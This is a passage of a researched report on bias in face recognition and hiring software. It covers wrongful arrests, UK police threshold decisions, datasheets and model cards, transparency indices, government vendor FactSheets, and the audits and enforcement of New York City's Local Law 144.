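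Repeated testing seems to have helped some companies reduce bias. The Federation examined eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. The differences in error rates by region, sex and age all shrank over time for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing, but grew for SenseTime. As with gender classification, developers can reduce the bias, but they are not obliged to act on published scores.

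### From a false match to a wrongful arrest

NIST's tests did not include surveillance images, which are what police usually have. Many investigators also use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is in the gallery, and an officer decides whether any of them is the suspect. Grother and colleagues point out that the algorithm's false match rate is then irrelevant and that the outcome depends entirely on the human review.

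According to the Federation, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had followed a mistaken face match by March 2026, and most were of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen. More balanced training data would not have prevented the decisions police made in two cases. In one, they searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, then steered the victim of an assault towards identifying Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail. In the other, detectives got no result from a poor image, so they searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom they thought the suspect resembled.

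The Federation is sceptical of some commentators' view that requiring extra confirmation of every match would remove most of the danger, because software tends to fail on the faces that people also find difficult, and people are worse at recognising faces of other races. A witness may not provide independent confirmation either, because the software picks out someone who looks like the culprit, and the witness may choose that person from a line-up for the same reason.

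The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. It relied on low-quality pictures and poorly trained staff, who followed, searched or expelled innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

### A fix that British police reversed

Police across the United Kingdom search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, roughly 25,000 times a month. In its *Summary* (2025), published in December, the Home Office described a test of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, and acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups. At one lower threshold, according to a news report in the AI Incident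 Database, searches for people who were not in the photographs being searched produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. The lost matches included false leads as well as genuine ones, so the drop does not show how many offenders the stricter setting would have missed. The intervention was specific, easy to apply and effective against the measured bias, but the chiefs dropped it because forces valued the extra leads more.

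The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025 and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The police were using software from 2020, although its manufacturer, Cognitec, had updated it several times since. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that in NIST's tests, Cognitec's false match rate for the group it performed worst on fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and 2024.

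The Home Office bought a replacement that it says has no significant bias at suitable settings, and expected to begin operational tests in early 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said forces could start adopting it in 2027. Meanwhile, the department relied on human review. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors reported that same month that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that a few had acted on matches without enough checking. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

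### Limits on police use

During the protests against police racism in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. These decisions removed three well-known suppliers, but police could buy from others. Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures from the internet, is now among the most widely used systems in American law enforcement. Congress has not enacted proposals for a national moratorium on government use.

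San Francisco and Boston prohibit police from using the technology, and Portland also bars private businesses from using it in public places. Montana and Utah require a warrant, while Maryland restricts searches to serious crimes and requires the authorities to tell the defence about them. Detroit police need other evidence before they put someone identified by the software in a line-up, which directly addresses the problem of lookalikes. The FBI and the New York Police Department send searches to trained specialists and treat a match only as a lead.

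Such rules work only if officers follow them and if the further evidence is sound. New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a match and a victim's identification, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described. In Florence, Kentucky, police policy already barred officers from treating a match as proof of identity, but a lawsuit alleges that a detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud on the basis of a match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage, which gives officers a personal reason to corroborate matches.

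The British government plans a statutory code, mandatory independent bias tests and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. In the United States, the Federation suggests requiring police to publish how many searches they run, how many lead to arrests and how often the match was wrong. Without these figures, a growing list of wrongful arrests could mean that the rules are failing, that police are searching more often, or that defence lawyers have learned to ask whether police ran a face search.

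## Documentation standards for datasets and models

The makers of the facial analysis software had given customers no benchmark figures that could have warned them of its errors, and buyers of other AI systems were just as poorly informed. A developer could use a dataset or trained model in a setting its creators had never tested, because nobody had recorded what the data contained or where the model failed. In 2018, two groups of researchers, both including Timnit Gebru, proposed that creators record this information in a standard form.

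Such a form could reduce harm in two ways. Creators filling it in might notice a problem and fix it before release. Or customers might read it, realise that the model does not suit their purpose and choose another.

### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because a small flaw in a capacitor may be harmless in one circuit and serious in another. Datasets need similar documentation because their flaws can spread through any system that learns from them.

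A datasheet for a dataset is a list of questions in seven groups. The groups cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, which uses are suitable, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Creators should read the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process because software would fill in the answers without making anyone think about them.

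Gebru and colleagues revised their questions after trials with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones that did not require a legal judgement.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a one- or two-page equivalent of dataset documentation for trained models. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results section matters most. In it, developers should report errors separately for each relevant group and for combinations such as age and gender, since an overall average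 can hide unequal error rates.

One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. Mitchell and colleagues intended it for uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and ruled out using it to detect emotions because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only appearance. The card's results show that the program was wrong unusually often when it classified older men as smiling, but they aren't broken down by race or skin type. Mitchell and colleagues list both as factors likely to matter, but the celebrity photographs they used had no labels for either. A buyer would therefore learn from the card that nobody had checked the program for racial differences, but would still not know whether it had any.

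A template like this is easy to adopt because a developer can fill one in without retraining the model, changing the product or getting permission from a regulator. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge some drawbacks, including the staff time it takes and the legal risk of revealing proprietary information.

The comparison with electronics is imperfect because component datasheets complement international standards for testing parts, while machine learning, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, had no standard stress tests. A model's developer chooses what to test and how to describe the results. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term.

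### Adoption by platforms, developers and the European Union

Gebru and colleagues circulated a draft proposing datasheets in March 2018, and by January 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting them in their product teams. Model cards spread most visibly on Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share models. A card there is the introductory file that accompanies a model, and the platform has guidelines for writing one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 42.8% of the 74,970 models hosted there in October 2022 had a card, but that those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

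Developers of frontier models publish longer documents called system cards, which usually cover a product's safeguards as well as the underlying model. OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in March 2023. System cards often include tests for dangerous abilities, and some companies' rules link these tests to particular safeguards. The cards are weaker on the subjects that prompted the original proposals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier developers rarely publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI, and that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness or privacy over time.

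The European Union has made some documentation compulsory. Article 53 of its AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the content they trained it on. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that includes a standard documentation form. Companies that do not sign the code must still obey the Act.

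Most of the documentation required by the EU AI Act goes to regulators and business customers, so the Act does not amount to a requirement for public model cards. Providers of free, open-source models are also exempt from most of it unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Few people who upload models to Hugging Face will therefore have to write more documentation than they do now.

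The Act separately requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. In late 2026, the duties on general-purpose models bind companies most clearly.

### Which sections developers fill in

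Developers describe how they built a model more readily than where it fails. Among the 32,111 model cards that Liang and colleagues examined, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. For the 100 most downloaded models, the figures were 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation. When developers did report results, they tended to give a single figure for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

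Only 2% of the cards covered environmental impact, and model-building software had written about 85% of those sections automatically. Automation evidently helps get sections filled in, but software can record a model's carbon emissions far more easily than it can predict how someone might misuse the model. Automatic entries also do nothing to encourage the reflection that Gebru and colleagues hoped for.

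Later studies used different samples and methods. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models by Pepe and colleagues. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual reading of 500 cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using information extracted by a program.

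| Study | Sample | Information about training | Information about limitations or bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | 74.3% have a training section | 17.4% |
| Pepe and colleagues | 159,000 models | 14% disclose training datasets | 18% |
| *Model Hubs and Beyond* | 500 cards | 32% describe the training data | 4% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | 39% name datasets | 17% |

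The near-identical figures for limitations in 2022 and 2026 do not prove that practice stayed the same, because Liang and colleagues searched for keywords and looked only at models with cards, while Erfan and colleagues included popular models with or without cards. Erfan and colleagues' extraction program also found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. This probably reflects a fault in the program, since Liang and colleagues had found many such statements.

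Results can vary widely depending on which models a study includes and how it defines "documented". *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that roughly 60% mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable, while *Model Hubs and Beyond* found that 1% did. Still, the three largest studies all found information about limitations or bias for fewer than a fifth of models.

Models that come from research tend to have better documentation. Erfan and colleagues found that 49% of models with both a linked paper and a named dataset recorded technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. Academic authors may be reusing text they already wrote for a journal or conference.

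Even a completed section may be of little use. Liang and colleagues quote one limitations section that warns that the model may have the same biases as the older model it builds on. This is probably true, but it does not identify which people the model treats worse or by how much.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Large AI companies can afford thorough documentation, but they also want to protect trade secrets and avoid lawsuits. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have scored these companies on 100 indicators of openness about things such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents the latest results, from December 2025.

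| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the improvement in 2024 to the researchers asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. As with the audits of facial analysis software, companies responded when outsiders measured them publicly on a specific task. However, some of the disclosures required little of them, such as statements that they had not used human labour to create training data.

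The drop in 2025 overstates the reversal. The researchers raised the standard for several indicators, added new ones and scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49 instead of 41.

But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. The stricter indicators seem unlikely to explain all of this, since Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost six points or fewer under the same rules. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

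IBM scored 95, so a company can meet almost all the indicators and stay in business. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

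The companies publish many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with those tests, so readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it had already seen the questions. Companies also reveal little about how people use their models and what effects this has, and someone would need that information to find out whether harm was falling.

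### What vendors tell public buyers

Public agencies should read documentation unusually closely, because they have to decide whether to buy systems that will affect residents. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments send to AI vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public-sector organisations, developed the form from earlier documentation proposals, including model cards. More than 300 of these organisations and hundreds of vendors have used it.

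Two researchers rated 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 receiving the top rating on that question. Twenty-two received the lowest rating for their description of training data. One wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way to measure performance. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so an agency could not compare two products or check either vendor's claims. Some vendors answered the performance question with marketing claims, such as a 70% to 90% reduction in the time needed to write a report.

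Interviews with 19 people at vendors and agencies help explain these gaps. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them as advertising. Vendors also fear that competitors will read the FactSheets, and they expect anything they send to a government to become public through records requests. Many cannot answer fully because they build on models such as GPT-4 and do not know what data the original developer used.

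The agencies wanted different things. One official worried about how training data might affect women and people of colour, while another cared only whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked. Officials who wanted technical detail often lacked the expertise to interpret it.

Kuehnert and colleagues volunteered with the coalition while studying it, which gave them good access but also a stake in its success. Their mostly critical findings suggest the stake did not make them lenient. The sample covers only vendors that chose to take part, so companies that declined may be even less forthcoming.

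### Effects on readers and on harm

Documentation can prevent harm only if someone acts on it, and few studies appear to examine what readers do with it. *Right the docs* (2023), which examines documentation for voice datasets, cites a 2021 paper in which Karen Boyd reported that datasheets help engineers notice and understand ethical problems in training data. This is evidence that documentation helps with an early step in preventing harm, but engineers would still have to reject or repair the dataset, possibly against the wishes of a manager with a deadline.

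Other readers may never open the document. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant said that some people read documentation only when they run into a problem, and wondered how many would read a whole card beforehand while "on the job".

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment on whether cards affect which models people choose. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with downloads of 92 similar models that received no new card. They estimated the effect as

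(change in downloads with a new card) − (change in downloads without one),

which removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

The employee added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2% with a new card and 2.4% without. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29% with a new card (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly without. With so few models, chance is a more likely explanation for the difference between the batches than the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect in the first batch. The holiday is a poor explanation because it fell within the three weeks after each batch.

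Downloads are a poor measure of safety, because a good model card might reduce them by warning off people whose needs the model doesn't suit. A better experiment would have developers or procurement officers choose among models, some of them unsuitable, and test whether documentation led to fewer bad choices.

Evidence that documentation reduced harm to the public is weaker still. The second sample card by Mitchell and colleagues covers a program that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The original version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version performed much better. But users had noticed the problem and the developers had fixed it before Mitchell and colleagues wrote the card, so the card did not cause the improvement. No published study appears to have compared injuries, wrongful refusals or similar outcomes with and without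 a datasheet or model card.

### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of documentation argue that accountability requires disclosure, because people cannot challenge a system they know nothing about. Kuehnert and colleagues cite work by Brauneis and Goodman, who examined records requests to 42 American agencies and found that governments lacked basic information about the algorithms they were using, including what data had gone into them. The hospital algorithm lends this view some support, since a card that listed "total medical costs" as the predicted quantity and "finding the sickest patients" as the intended use might have alerted a careful buyer to the mismatch.

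Critics worry that disclosure replaces accountability. A vendor fills in a form, an agency files it, and both can claim to have acted responsibly although nobody has checked the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that documentation can appear open without giving outsiders anything they can verify. The GovAI Coalition's reviews mainly check whether a FactSheet is complete, not whether it is accurate.

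The precondition argument goes too far if it means that accountability always requires disclosure first. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the companies' systems without relying on their documentation. But outsiders cannot test every system this way, and the hospital study depended on unusual access to data.

The evidence that documentation replaces testing is also incomplete. Kuehnert and colleagues show that FactSheets are inadequate for judging quality, but not that agencies would have tested the products themselves without the forms. Many local governments lack the staff to do so, and without even a vague FactSheet they may have no information at all. Officials in the interviews found the forms useful for starting a conversation, since a vague answer gave them something specific to ask about.

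The effect of disclosure therefore depends on whether anyone can check the answers and refuse to buy when they are missing or false. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and advise governments to combine FactSheets with independent audits, trial runs and tests of the system itself.

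## New York City's law on biased hiring software

A government that asks a software vendor for a FactSheet has to take most of the answers on trust. New York City tried a stronger form of disclosure for hiring software, and since July 2023 has required employers to have an outside auditor test certain tools for bias and to publish the results. Researchers had carried out earlier outside audits, such as those of facial analysis software, voluntarily. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to make bias audits of commercial algorithms compulsory.

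Employers use hiring software to score CVs, rank applicants and decide who gets an interview. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that developers build these tools on data that does not adequately reflect all workers. The tools can therefore turn away qualified people because of race, sex, ethnicity or disability, and sometimes even the employer cannot explain why. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination.

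The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then held two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules and twice delayed the start. The law covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), these employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that it will be used and what it assesses. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation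 per day.

Wright and colleagues describe how the law was meant to work. Applicants would read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, and the risk of losing applicants or attracting federal investigators would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

### The impact ratio

The main statistic in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares a group with the most successful group:

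impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. Auditors repeat the calculation for each racial or ethnic group and for each combination of race and sex.

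Many tools score candidates without selecting anyone. Auditors of these tools replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This makes different tools easy to compare, but it can miss a disparity at the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose an employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median, giving both groups a ratio of 1, even if nearly everyone in the top 5% was a man.

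American employers usually judge the ratio against 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would fall below that if the software advanced one fewer woman. The EEOC calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", since a low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove that an employer broke the law.

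Local Law 144 sets no limit on how large a disparity a hiring tool may produce. If an audit shows that a tool advances Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, the law allows the employer to keep using it as long as the employer publishes that figure. The law specifies who must measure bias and how, but it doesn't require employers to reduce the bias or offer guidance on doing so.

### A search of 391 employers

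In October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
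|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The rate among all employers may be lower, because the sample consisted mainly of firms that hire Cornell graduates and the list behind it included firms already known to have posted audits. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. Emails to the employers also revealed two audits the students had missed.

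The students often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and most applicants would probably have given up sooner. None of the audits explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The theory of change therefore fails early, because applicants cannot avoid a biased tool if they never see or understand the audit.

The search does not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not use hiring software, and others may have been waiting for an auditor or have posted their audits somewhere obscure. Still others may use the software but have decided that the law does not cover them. Under the department's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical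 software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own decisions.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot calculate a violation rate, because they do not know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

One employer did report changing its hiring to comply. It used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. This protects applicants there from biased software, but human reviewers assess them instead, and the employer does not have to audit those reviewers' decisions. Nobody has measured whether those applicants are better off.

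### The quality of the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues continued the search until November 2024 and found 116 audits, which 31 organisations had posted in 44 reports. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code for others to check. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

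In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. The two figures differ partly because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The reports that Wright and colleagues analysed contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%. With that many comparisons, some between small groups, a fair tool could also produce a low ratio by chance.

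Neither figure shows how many hiring tools are biased, because employers can choose what to publish. People in the auditing industry told Groves and colleagues, in interviews for a companion study, that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not find out why.

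An employer's lawyers may have good reason to advise against publishing a bad audit result. The law penalises employers for withholding one, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year. But a published result might supply evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more.

Even the published ratios are uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave such people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that *n* known members of a group applied and the tool selected *s* of them, while *x* further applicants did not state their group. If all *x* of them belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

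*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. If the earlier example also had 20 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/120 (33%) to 60/120 (50%). With the men's rate still at 50%, the women's impact ratio could range from 0.67 to 1.

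Under this extreme assumption, the true ratio might be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check. The figure drops to 28% if the missing applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. This second assumption is more realistic, although people who leave the question blank may differ from those who answer it.

Some audits reveal little about the employer that posted them. The rules let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could in theory post an audit that includes none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appear to include results from the same analyses.

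Auditors may also use test data when too little real data is available, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores would be similar for every group, no matter how biased the tool was.

The audits also cannot show whether the tools became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and few gave enough detail to show whether the software had changed. Employers sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier figures were available only if someone had saved a copy.

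### Enforcement before and after the state's review

Mayuga (2025), then commissioner of the department that enforces the law, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga added that few people had complained and promised to continue an "education-first approach".

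The lack of complaints may be partly due to how hard it was to make one. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells the bias audits the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

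The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of those who did them, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. The Comptroller's auditors also found that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

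These 17 were only possible violations, and the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so the sample was favourable. The comparison does not cover employers that published nothing.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations that nobody has reported, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified. It said it relies on complaints because its resources are limited.

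Resources have since become less of an obstacle. Samuel Levine, a former director of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department around the start of 2026. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), delivered in May, describes a budget of $78.5 million and authorisation for 561 staff, the most in the department's history, although only 409 were in post. His AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

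The department may still spend most of its new money on other work. The May testimony described cases about delivery workers' pay, shift scheduling and hidden fees, but did not mention Local Law 144. A new research division will use data analysis to strengthen wage and hour enforcement, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the hiring law when they published in 2025, and none appears to have become public since.

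The City Council passed a related measure in December 2025, but it does not strengthen the original law or change private employers' duties. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, including how the city hires them. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it and expires once the report is submitted.

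### Choices that weakened the law

The most damaging choice was to let employers decide whether the law applies to them. Industry lobbying helped narrow the definition of a covered tool, according to Groves and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues. The law also provides no formal way to challenge an employer's interpretation. A definition based on what the software does, such as scoring or ranking applicants, would be easier to enforce because an inspector could check the product without establishing how much weight a manager gave its output.

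The city's reliance on complaints made this worse. Applicants seldom know whether software rejected them, let alone whether the employer's use of it meets the legal definition, and the law does not allow them to sue. Wright and colleagues say the law also gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But Timko and Schmidt, summarising the Comptroller's findings, say the law allows proactive enforcement and the department rarely uses it. If Timko and Schmidt are right, the department could start looking for violations without the council amending the law.

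Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in a single register. Employers would also have to keep old audits online and use a standard, machine-readable format that identifies the version of the tool. The agency could then see which employers had failed to renew an audit, and researchers could compare the same tool from one year to the next. Because the register would not reveal employers that had wrongly exempted themselves, the law would also need a clearer definition of the tools it covers.

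The law did not require anyone to fix a biased tool, so disclosure could replace accountability, as critics of documentation standards had feared. While the department was still drafting its rules, Schwarz argued for the New York Civil Liberties Union in *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools* that the law fell "far short" of comprehensive protection, and urged the department to strengthen the rules.

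Banning every tool with a ratio below 0.8 would create other problems. Auditors could choose whichever data put a tool just above 0.8, and a low ratio in a small group might be due to chance. The law could instead require an employer whose tool has a low ratio to investigate the cause, correct any bias it found and publish the results of a new test. That would be closer to a workable intervention, because it would specify an action and produce figures from before and after it.

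But employers may not be able to make such corrections themselves. Most rent their software from vendors, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the model and its training data. New York City has authority over local employers but not developers based elsewhere. An employer could stop using a biased product or press the vendor to change it, but a small customer would have little influence.

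### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination suits can be brought directly against vendors. The "disparate impact" provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 let applicants challenge a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Burrows explains that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

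The best-known case against a vendor is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 a federal court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The judge later ruled that claims under California law could proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

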